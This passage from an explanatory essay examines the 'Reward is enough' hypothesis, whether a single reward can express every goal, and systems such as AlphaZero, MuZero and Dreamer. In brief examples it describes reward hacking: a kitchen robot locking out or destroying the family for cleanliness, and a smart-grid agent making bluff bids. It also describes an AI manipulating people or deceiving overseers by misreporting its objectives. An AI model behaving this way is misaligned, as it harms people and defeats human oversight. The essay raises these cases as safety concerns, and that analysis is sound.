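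Silver and colleagues acknowledge the success of systems that learn to predict text, but doubt that prediction alone is enough for language. People use gestures as well as words, and they talk while doing things together, such as carrying awkward furniture. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on the customer. People also have to talk about problems that no existing text covers, such as how to control a new disease. An agent might learn language because understanding a warning keeps it safe and negotiating gets it food.

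This explains why language would be useful to an agent, but not how the agent would start using it. Its first word earns no reward if nobody else talks. It has a lot to gain from talking when others already do, but then they supply the vocabulary and grammar. The argument therefore works best where people have already developed a language for the agent to learn.

Silver and colleagues partly accept this in their discussion of imitation. In behavioural cloning, the usual method, a program gets a record of a teacher's observations and actions and learns to reproduce the actions. A baby watching its mother has no such record. It has to work out how her body corresponds to its own, and it does better to copy her choice of food than her exact muscle movements. Silver and colleagues speculate that reward could drive this kind of learning too. If so, an agent could learn from other people's discoveries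 without repeating all their mistakes.

### What the paper leaves open

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say that learning speed depends on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's built-in biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The successful algorithm may be one that nobody has discovered yet.

"Reward is enough" doesn't require agents to start as blank slates either. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so an agent needs innate knowledge in some environments. Evolution supplies this knowledge in animals, and a designer would have to supply it in a machine.

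Sutton clarified the scope of the claim in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson asked whether the paper should have covered how agents build models of the world. Sutton answered that it couldn't, because it was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He said an agent needs a model to get reward, so reward drives it to create one. On this reading, what Loosemore called extra machinery is part of the solution, and showing that an agent needs a lot of it does not refute the paper.

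The paper argues that other principles fall short as statements of the problem. Learning to predict gives an agent no rule for choosing actions. Learning from a fixed set of data limits an agent mostly to what the data contain, and even a huge record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Some neuroscientists propose that brains minimise surprise, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers treating low surprise as an internal reward. Silver and colleagues had already objected that minimising surprise doesn't let us direct an agent towards a wide range of goals, such as checkmating an opponent.

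### Is the argument circular?

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks the argument is circular. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he points out that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares them with the student in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

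Sutton partly concedes this. He told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the definition covers only one step of the argument. Whether a robot would have to understand speech to keep a kitchen clean depends on what kitchens are like, and we could be wrong about that. A robot might score very well by locking everyone out, without understanding speech at all.

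The hypothesis can therefore be tested, but only if someone names the environment, the reward and the expected ability in advance. Otherwise its defenders can explain away any result. They can say that an agent scored well without learning to talk because its environment didn't require language, or that it scored poorly because it wasn't powerful enough. The paper sets no such test for general intelligence, so Roitblat's complaint is fair to that extent.

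Roitblat also warns against assuming that every ability has a purpose, using an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The decorated triangular spaces in St Mark's Cathedral in Venice exist because arches leave gaps where they meet, not because anyone wanted a place for decoration. Calculus may be similar, since our ancestors never needed it to survive. Silver and colleagues could reply that calculus depends on more general abilities that were useful, which is plausible but hard to check after the fact.

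### Behaviourists, entrepreneurs and criminals

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, people have to tell the robot what it must not do, because it can hardly learn "thou shalt not kill" by trial and error, and a more capable robot needs more of these constraints.

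This serious objection to the robot is weaker against the hypothesis, because a machine that disposed of a whole family would need excellent perception and planning. The example suggests that a reward maximiser could be both intelligent and horrible. Glukhov himself lists the paperclip maximiser as a variant of the paper's hypothesis. His example is a stronger objection to the hypothesis when the shortcut is easy, as with the locked door, because the robot can then earn the reward without the abilities the paper lists.

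Glukhov also traces the paper back to behaviourism. Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection by saying that an RL agent can build and use internal states, but Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never denied that such states exist. They treated these states as secondary to an organism's history of reinforcement. Sutton gives a better answer in AIhub, where he says that RL researchers study "the algorithms by which things are constructed" inside the mind. But the paper still resembles behaviourism when it explains a human ability by the rewards it might have brought.

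Another ancestor, according to Glukhov, is *Homo economicus*, the economist's imaginary person who always pursues wealth efficiently. Real people don't always do this. The typical innovator can expect little or no reward, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, and many criminals would earn more over their lifetimes doing something else.

One reply is that the reward in a brain isn't money. An entrepreneur may value independence, and a criminal may learn mostly from rewards that come quickly. Hanson gave Sutton an example from animal research, in which rats kept pressing a lever for food even though they could eat from a free bowl. Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include something for understanding the world. That may be true, but until someone can identify these rewards independently, the claim that people maximise them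 predicts very little. Chomsky made the same complaint about Skinner. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, add that a single number may be the wrong kind of reward when goals conflict.

### Can reward supply anything new?

Roitblat writes, "Rewards select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives." A mouse in a cave won't learn to fly or to navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. He makes the same point about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its designers gave it the rules, a search method and a neural network that turns a board position into a probability for each move. It didn't have to discover that it was playing a game, and it couldn't have switched to Monopoly.

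DeepMind gave AlphaZero the moves it could choose from in Go, at most 361 points on each turn, but not the strategy or the new openings it found. Those developed through many small changes to the network, selected by reward. Roitblat's stronger argument is that a general intelligence must find its own way of representing a problem. AlphaZero doesn't show that a reward learner can do this outside board games.

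Glukhov makes a similar distinction between improvements and inventions, using codes that protect messages from errors. Sending each bit of a four-bit message three times takes 12 bits. A block code needs only seven, because it adds just three check bits, each of which depends on several bits of the message. With either code, the receiver can correct any single error. Glukhov says one can't imagine weighing benefits against drawbacks ever leading from the first kind of code to the second.

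But a learner that got more reward for short, reliable messages would have a reason to prefer the block code, so the difficulty lies in finding it. There are about 5 × 10³³ ways to assign seven-bit strings to the 16 possible messages, so blind trial and error is hopeless. A better search might succeed, and failing to imagine one is weak evidence that none exists. Hanson recalls that the psychologist David Rumelhart called this kind of reasoning "proof by lack of imagination". The objection therefore works against crude learning methods, as does Loosemore's example of the student and the equation.

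### What evolution had already done

Animals are weaker evidence for "Reward is enough" if they learn little of their behaviour. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. Young animals start with highly structured brain connections, which let them learn very fast, whereas artificial networks need enormous numbers of labelled examples. If Zador is right, the squirrel's own experience of hunger explains only a small part of its skill with nuts.

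Silver and colleagues can answer that evolution also maximises a reward, namely reproductive success. Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain was described earlier, objects in his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough* that the paper doesn't clearly separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution is the reward maximiser, he says, the paper's claim is "entirely trivial", since we already know that evolution produced perception and language. If the claim is that a single reward signal teaches an animal everything during its life, he thinks it is mostly false, because the brain also has innate circuits and other kinds of learning.

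The second half of this dilemma is convincing, but Byrnes argues the first half a little too hastily. Glukhov notes that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Plants faced the same natural world and the same pressure to reproduce as our ancestors, but never developed language. A defender can say that a rooted plant has little use for planning, so it was never under pressure to become intelligent. But then a rich world and a reward aren't enough, because the agent also needs a body and a brain that make intelligence useful. Evolution shows that selection for reproduction can produce general intelligence, but not that it usually does.

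For AI, the evolutionary version would mean searching through whole agent designs and keeping those that score well. The existence of human beings suggests that this could work eventually, but evolution took billions of years to produce them. The paper's conjecture is about agents that learn from their own experience, so evolution's success doesn't support it without an account of who or what will supply the design those agents start with.

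### More than one learning signal

Byrnes also argues that even a well-designed learner may need several reward signals. For example, a young bird must learn to sing but also has to find food. Suppose an hour of singing earns a reward from 1 to 10, depending on the quality of the song, and an hour of foraging always earns 5. A beginner whose singing earns 1 will forage instead and never improve. If bad singing earned more, the bird would practise, but it would also learn to sing badly.

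According to Byrnes, real birds solve this with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better. Another part, which decides how the bird spends its time, gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

A commenter on *Reward Is Not Enough* suggested that this was just a shortcut taken by evolution, and that a far-sighted learner could manage with one reward. If each hour of practice in the example raises the score by 1 until it reaches 10, singing earns 155 over twenty hours and foraging earns 100, so practice is worth it. But the singer is behind for the first eight hours, and a beginner cannot know that it will catch up. The commenter thought an agent with enough experience would learn to expect such improvements. After discussing this with Byrnes, the commenter withdrew most of the argument and agreed that a perfect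 reward might be enough in principle, but a single reward may not be in practice.

Byrnes's other biological example is a camper called Ned, whose redesigned brain changes all its connections to make bad experiences less likely. Ned wakes up to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. His brain learns to avoid camping there, which is useful, but it also learns to keep his eyes shut when something scuttles and to stop recognising spiders. To prevent this kind of wishful thinking, the parts of a mind that work out what is true need a signal for accuracy, separate from the reward.

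The corridor learner of the first section already has such a signal. Its update rule makes its values more accurate, not simply higher. If the rule only raised them, the agent would soon expect high reward from dead ends. So even one of the simplest RL methods contains a part that isn't trained to maximise reward. This supports Byrnes, but it also supports the reply he anticipates, that a system with several components would still be RL, only more sophisticated. Byrnes says he would accept that, though he didn't get that impression from the paper or its title.

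Byrnes's last example, about safety, is an AI that designs a solar panel and reports to people on its progress. If the same reward trains both its designs and its words, it may learn to say whatever helps the project, even if that means manipulating people. Byrnes would therefore train its choice of words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication. He admits that he has no specific plan, and that parts of a system with different goals might try to trick each other. The designers would also need a reliable way to recognise honesty, or the second reward would only teach the AI to sound honest.

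### A description, a bet or a recipe

The hypothesis holds up against most of these objections as a description of what intelligence is for, partly because it rules out so little. It can still be useful, because asking what reward an ability brings helps to explain why an animal has it and how it fits with the animal's other abilities. But we may learn little about a mind from a good description of the behaviour it produces. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which is mainly about what tasks a reward can express, notes that researchers still need to assess whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

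"Reward is enough" doesn't work as a recipe for building general intelligence, because it doesn't specify the algorithm, the environment or the starting knowledge, or estimate the resources required. Sutton's remark about the problem and the solution suggests that he didn't intend it as a recipe, although the phrase "a complete pathway" encourages that reading.

The research bet that agents will go further by trial and error in the world than by learning only from existing data is still open, and Silver and Sutton have since pursued it in a more ambitious programme. The lecture mentioned in the first section, *Reward is Enough*, from Precup's later course at McGill University, describes the paper as a thought experiment and offers a different slogan: "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough". This version keeps the emphasis on acting with a purpose but leaves out reward. It is easier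 to defend, though it also fits systems that get most of their knowledge from sources other than interaction. More than five years after Byrnes posted *Reward Is Not Enough*, a commenter called it prescient because AI systems now have a huge predictive core with comparatively little RL on top. That is evidence about what has worked so far, and it counts against the bet only if more RL in richer environments fails to change the balance.

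## Whether one number can express every goal

If every goal can be written as a reward, it makes little difference whether we say that intelligence needs goals or that it needs reward. Richard Sutton thinks every goal can be written this way. His 2004 reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues quote, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing, on average, the total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time.

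The claim that one number can express every goal is independent of the claim that reward is enough, which is about the abilities an agent would develop by maximising reward. Collecting pebbles might require every human ability even if no reward could express the goal of keeping one's promises. There might also be a perfect reward for keeping promises that no learner ever works out how to earn.

### Two rooms and two buttons

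Suppose an agent visits room 1 and then room 2, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The buttons don't affect where it goes. We want it to press the same colour in both rooms, but either colour is fine. The reward is a Markov reward, which means it can depend only on the agent's latest experience, in this case the current room and the button pressed there.

Let a and b be the rewards for red and blue in room 1, and c and d the rewards for red and blue in room 2, with any discount already applied.

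| Room 1, room 2 | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Yes | a + c |
| Blue, blue | Yes | b + d |
| Red, blue | No | a + d |
| Blue, red | No | b + c |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, so no choice of rewards works. Rewarding red in both rooms, for example, would make blue-blue the worst policy, even though it is acceptable. The proof also holds if the agent moves between the rooms repeatedly, because a, b, c and d can stand for the discounted totals over all its visits.

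*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by David Abel and colleagues, uses the reverse of this example, in which the agent has to do different things in the two states. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and prove that, for some environments and some such sets, no Markov reward makes the acceptable policies better than all the others. They prove the same for tasks defined by a ranking of policies or of sequences of events.

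The theorem doesn't show that this happens in every environment. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates it as holding for any finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, we can always give a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

The problem also arises outside specially built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two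 environments without any single reward working in both.

We can fix the two-room example by giving the agent a memory. If the state in room 2 includes the colour pressed in room 1, we can give a reward of 1 for a match. The example therefore shows that a reward can be too limited to express a goal under one description of the world, and that a richer description may solve the problem.

Bowling and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, raise a different objection. If a goal is just a list of acceptable policies, the agent has little left to work out, whereas intelligence is supposed to involve finding out how to achieve a goal.

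### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues instead start from preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does over some period. Since the world involves chance, the preferences also cover lotteries between histories. They prefer one policy to another if, from some point onward, they always prefer the lottery of histories it produces. They then consider five conditions, called axioms:

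1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, we prefer one or are indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If we like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, we like A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** If we prefer an apple to a banana, we also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the two coins are weighted, provided they have the same weighting.
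4. **Continuity.** If we rank an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** If the same event comes before two histories, it multiplies the strength of our preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that preferences satisfy them exactly when we can give each history a number, its utility, and rank lotteries by their average utility. We can then use the change in the history's utility at each step as a reward of sorts. But that change may depend on everything that has happened so far, which the agent and its designer may be unable to remember in full.

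The fifth condition removes the need for memory. With it, the utility u of a history that begins with event t and continues with h is:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the event, and the empty history has a utility of 0. If the event has a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.5, and the rest of the history has a utility of 4, the whole history has a utility of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. This is the discounted sum from the first section, except that the discount can vary from event to event. Bowling and colleagues prove that such an r and γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions.

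The two rooms break the fifth condition. We prefer red in room 2 after red in room 1, but blue after blue. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or cancel it, but can't reverse it.

Under the theorem, whether reward can express all goals depends on whether they all satisfy the five conditions. Sutton could say that anything that violates them isn't a proper goal, but that would make the hypothesis true mostly by definition. It's more informative to look at goals people actually have.

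### Goals that break the conditions

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, so it rules out having no view. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, as a small bonus can show. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, an extra £100 a year should decide the matter. But a person who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician often still can't choose after the law firm adds £100. A designer who turns this person's goals into a reward has to invent a ranking that the person doesn't have.

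Goals that include a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1%. The fast route earns £20 with a 2% chance of an accident, and the slow route earns £10 with none, so the firm chooses the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the van goes out or stays in the depot, where it earns nothing and has no accidents. The fast route then earns £10 on average with a 1% chance of an accident, which is allowed, while the slow route earns £5 on average. The firm switches to the fast route, even though the coin toss affects both options equally.

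Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same kind. The firm's goal is arguably a bad one, since the fast route is just as dangerous on the days when the van goes out. If the firm cared about accidents in themselves, it could assign a penalty to each one, and its preferences would satisfy independence. But regulators do set limits on averages, and an AI that has to respect them has a goal that this kind of reward doesn't fully express.

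People's choices also violate the axioms in many psychological experiments, including those of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behaviour used to pursue it. This is reasonable when people misjudge the odds and would change their minds if someone explained the mistake, but less convincing when they understand that their choices violate an axiom and still stand by them.

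Ordinary goals probably break the fifth condition more often than the others. Whether it's good to hand someone £50 depends on whether we borrowed it from them, and whether it's fair to take the last biscuit depends on who took the last one yesterday. The designer can often repair these cases by recording in the state who is owed money or who took the last biscuit, if they know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

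The condition also excludes events that make whatever follows matter more. Someone might think that having a child does this to the rest of their life, which would require a γ above 1. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ can be any number from 0 upwards, the condition is equivalent to the simpler requirement that adding the same event to the start of two histories never changes which one we prefer.

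### Keeping a running total

An agent can sometimes use a summary of its history instead of remembering all of it. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a quantity called stock to the state. Without discounting, stock is a starting number plus the sum of all rewards so far.

They use the example of an agent that should collect exactly three apples. A plain reward of 1 per apple would make it collect as many as it could. Instead, the stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and the goal is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. We can turn this into an ordinary reward by paying the agent for each reduction in the distance from 0 and charging it for each increase:

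| Apples collected | Stock | Distance from 0 | Reward for the latest apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 3 | |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the stock starts at −2, the same agent collects two apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any of several scores, which they chose by setting its starting stock.

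Hunger works in a similar way. An animal wants to keep its body near a certain state, not to eat as much as possible, so food is worth more to it the further its body is from that state. Psychologists in Hull's tradition called this gap a drive. With separate stocks for food and water, a single reward can make eating attractive to a hungry animal and drinking attractive to a thirsty one.

Stock helps with goals that depend on the past, but it can't repair a goal that breaks independence. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that stock can turn a goal into an ordinary reward only if the goal amounts to maximising the average of some function of the final total. With discounting, the function must also behave suitably when the total shrinks.

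One goal that fails this test is to treat any chance of a loss as unacceptable. Once some risk is unavoidable, an agent with this goal treats a 1% chance of a loss as no better than a certain loss, and no average can rank them equally. Ávila Pires and colleagues' planning method can still handle this goal in tasks of limited length without discounting.

But this failure may not matter much in practice. If we reward the agent for finishing without a loss, it will choose a riskless policy whenever there is one, and otherwise it will make a loss as unlikely as it can. The resulting policy is also best under the original goal. The reward doesn't reproduce the person's whole ranking, but a designer usually doesn't need it to.

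The numbers in a reward can also differ without changing the goal, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. We could give the apple collector no reward until it stopped, then penalize it for its distance from 0, and the ranking of policies would stay the same. Abel and Ho compare reward to the syntax of a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning, which can stay the same when the wording changes.

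Some changes to a reward also change the goal it expresses. Abel and Ho imagine a marathon runner who motivates herself by trying to run faster than the day before. If she counts every improvement but ignores every setback, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again forever. The apple reward avoids this problem because the agent loses exactly as much by moving away from the target as it gains by moving back.

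### Can conflicting aims always be combined?

Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligence consists largely of weighing conflicting objectives. An animal has to deal with hunger, thirst and pain, and a speaker may want to persuade someone now without losing their trust later. Silver and colleagues wrote in "Reward is enough" that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting limits which compromises an agent can find.

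Suppose a self-driving taxi has three ways of making a trip, which we score for speed and safety:

| Trip | Speed | Safety | Equal weights | Speed × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Many passengers would choose the balanced trip, even though it never has the highest weighted average of speed and safety, whatever the weights. If speed has a weight of w and safety has 1 − w, the fast trip scores 10w and the careful trip scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced trip. If we multiply each trip's speed and safety scores instead, the balanced trip scores highest.

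The product is still one number. To turn it into a reward at each step, we would have to keep running totals of speed and safety in the state, as with the apples. So Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighted sums are too narrow, but this doesn't show that a single number is too narrow. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, objectives can be combined into one number if the resulting preferences satisfy the first four conditions. That number may depend on the whole history, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can write it down.

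Strict priority, which Vamplew and colleagues also mention, is a better example against the single number. Suppose safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. We could try a huge penalty for accidents, say 1,000 points, with speed worth at most 10. But a one-in-a-million chance of an accident then lowers the expected score by only 0.001 points, so the taxi will accept that risk to gain a single point for speed. Any finite penalty has this problem. Strict priority violates continuity, because no lottery with any extra danger is as good as a slightly slower trip.

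Few people seem to give safety strict priority. Anyone who drives across town for a better restaurant accepts a small risk of death for a small pleasure. A large penalty may therefore describe what people want better than strict priority does. Some people, however, do hold absolute prohibitions, for instance against torture, that they would not trade for any benefit.

Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no randomness, some set of Markov rewards can single it out. In the two-room example, let the first reward be +1 for red in room 1 and −1 for red in room 2, let the second be the reverse, and require that neither total be negative. If the colours match, both totals are 0, and if they don't, one total is −1.

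But an agent that tosses a coin in each room also gets 0 on average for both rewards, even though its colours match only half the time. Applying the requirement to averages therefore works only for agents that don't act at random. Bowling and colleagues add that multiple rewards can express more than one reward can only by breaking at least one of the axioms.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, arguing that no single signal in the brain could serve as a universal reward because the relative value of, say, food and water changes with the animal's needs. This is weak evidence by itself, since a single reward that depends on hunger and thirst would produce the same change. Their evidence that brains have several learning systems is stronger and agrees with what Byrnes says about songbirds. However, it concerns how brains are built, whereas the reward hypothesis only requires that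 one number could describe the animal's goals.

Another argument against giving an agent a single reward number applies even if one number can express every goal. An agent that receives only a total score can't tell how much of it came from safety and how much from speed, so it has to learn again when its owner's priorities change. An agent that receives separate scores can learn policies for many different priorities and switch between them almost at once.

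### A single number as a danger

Vamplew and colleagues think building a general AI around one reward would be unwise even if it worked. A designer has to combine everything that matters into one number before training, and a capable agent will pursue that number even where the designer got it wrong. They suggest that a smart-grid agent rewarded only for cutting a household's energy costs might learn to manipulate the market with bluff bids.

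Reward functions for self-driving cars show how badly people can set the trade-offs. Ávila Pires and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues (2023) examined publicly available ones and found that, even under the most cautious, a car would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The designers had presumably meant to discourage crashes, but they set the penalty far too low relative to the other rewards.

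Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The system learns policies for different trade-offs between its objectives, then selects one and carries it out. A person or another AI then reviews the result. If the system gave too little weight to safety, the reviewer can choose a different policy without retraining the system. If an objective was missing, the designers have to change the system to include it.

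In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should recognise its uncertainty and ask a person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report what it did. Because it keeps its objectives separate, it can explain which one it gave up and what the alternatives were.

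Scoring each objective separately would help most with mistakes like the crash penalty, where the designers listed the right objectives but weighted them badly. It would help much less with an objective that nobody thought of. A kitchen robot with separate scores for cleanliness and speed might still lock the children out, and neither score would reveal the problem. The system also needs a rule for choosing between its objectives, and the designers can get that rule wrong.

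The proposal also relies on people being able to understand and correct the system. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman AI might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They still think separate objectives would make such an AI more transparent than a single reward would. That seems plausible if the AI reports its trade-offs honestly, but a deceptive AI could misreport several numbers as easily as one.

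## Learning without human data: from AlphaZero to the 2026 start-ups

In a board game, the only goal is to win, so there is no need to combine conflicting aims into one number. This makes board games a good test of how much a system can learn from reward without human examples. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, was trained without any human games. Researchers have since tried related methods in more complicated environments, and two start-ups are now pursuing them.

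### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a search procedure with a neural network, which gives each move a probability and the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network starts with random settings, so at first its outputs are worthless. It improves by repeating four steps:

1. Before each move, the search runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined, uses the network to evaluate that position, and adds the result to a running average for every move along the line.
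2. AlphaZero picks a move, favouring the ones that the simulations tried most often. The same network then plays the other side.
3. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.
4. An update changes the network so that its value for each position in the game moves towards the final result. Its probabilities move towards the share of simulations that tried each move.

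Within a simulation, the search always follows the move with the highest score. Leaving out a constant, the score is:

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that chose this move. The second term makes the search try promising moves it has rarely examined.

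Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3. After 16 simulations, 12 have tried A, with an average value of 0.1, and 4 have tried B, with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.32 and B scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.74, so the next simulation tries B. If these averages held, B would get about 94% of the 800 simulations. The update would then push the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.94, so the next search from a similar position would start with a better guess.

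This avoids a weakness of Michie's matchboxes, which gave credit to every move in a won game, including the blunders. AlphaZero uses the result of the game only to correct its estimates of how good each position is. It learns which moves to favour from its search, so a blunder isn't directly reinforced when the opponent blunders later and loses.

Playing against itself also helps AlphaZero with sparse reward. A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results. AlphaZero's opponent is always as strong as it is, so it wins about as often as it loses, even when it plays badly. Few problems outside games come with an opponent who is always at the right level.

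AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours on thousands of specialised processors, playing 44 million games. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

An experiment with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, shows how much the search contributes. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network without search reached 3,055. A player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 200,000. Loosemore could point to this gap as evidence that the program's strength comes mostly from additional machinery. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and the search relies on evaluations that the network learned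 from the results of its own games.

### What MuZero adds

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game in order to know which position follows each imagined move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, learns a world model that does this job. It uses three networks:

1. One turns recent observations into an internal state, which is a list of numbers.
2. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward.
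3. A third takes an internal state and produces a value and move probabilities, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search then runs entirely on internal states. To train, MuZero takes a short stretch of a game it has played and predicts the reward, value and good moves at each step, given the actions it took. Training then compares these predictions with what happened and corrects them. Internal states do not have to look like a board, so training does not push MuZero to represent a background pattern in a video game if the pattern never affects the score.

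MuZero therefore supports Sutton's remark that reward drives an agent to create a model, but it also shows that a model learned this way is limited. In Tolman's maze, nothing would train a MuZero agent to represent the layout until food appeared, whereas the rats seem to have learned it before then.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games. For the Atari record it used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. The human tester whose scores are the usual baseline practised each game for about two hours.

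MuZero doesn't need the rules of a game to plan, but it practises inside a program that enforces them, reports the score and, in board games, lists the legal moves in the current position.

### Three wider tests

In 2023 a DeepMind team tested whether reward could teach an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. The agent was trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate an enormous number of tasks. A task might require the agent to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet, and a hidden rule might create one when a yellow sphere touches a purple pyramid. The agent got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones, so it earned more reward if it experimented first and then used what it learned.

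After billions of steps of training, the agent could solve unfamiliar XLand tasks within a few minutes, about as fast as human players. Its network stayed fixed during those minutes, so it adapted using only its memory. This speed is impressive, but the comparison excludes both the agent's training and the human players' prior experience. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so we can't infer from the result how the agent would handle real-world tasks.

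Minecraft is harder to learn, because one of its well-known goals, getting a diamond, takes thousands of actions. A player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe, smelt iron for a still better one, and then find a diamond deep underground. In *Nature* in 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their system Dreamer had done this without human examples.

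Dreamer learns a world model that predicts what it will see and how much reward it will get, and trains its policy on short sequences that the model generates. In Minecraft, it found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, and the training took roughly nine days on a single graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier Minecraft player, which used harder controls, first learned from about 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and made almost no progress when trained without it.

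But Hafner's team also rewarded Dreamer for progress towards the diamond. In each episode, it got 1 point the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to the diamond itself. Like a small reward for each correct door in the corridor with ten doors per cell, these points remove much of the difficulty. The team also made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because an agent that acts partly at random rarely keeps hitting the same block long enough to break it.

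Hafner and colleagues also found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on learning to predict images, and much less on what its world model learned from predicting reward and value. MuZero learns its model without predicting images, so a model shaped mainly by reward can be enough for Atari and board games. In Dreamer, however, reward mostly affected how the agent used knowledge it had acquired in another way, as food did for Tolman's rats.

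The third test concerns the learning rule, which people had designed in all these systems. In another 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues used a machine to find one. A second network observed an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced the targets used to train the agent. The researchers ran many agents on the 57 Atari games and adjusted the second network to increase the reward the agents earned. The agents also made predictions with no predefined meaning, which the second network had to learn how to use.

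The best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game. On Atari, it outperformed the rules people had designed, including MuZero's, and it also did well on games that weren't used to discover it. Part of a learner's initial design can therefore come from maximising reward, which partly answers the complaint that "Reward is enough" doesn't say who supplies that design. The researchers still wrote the method for improving the rule and chose the games.

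None of the five systems learned from human play, but all of them had additional ingredients:

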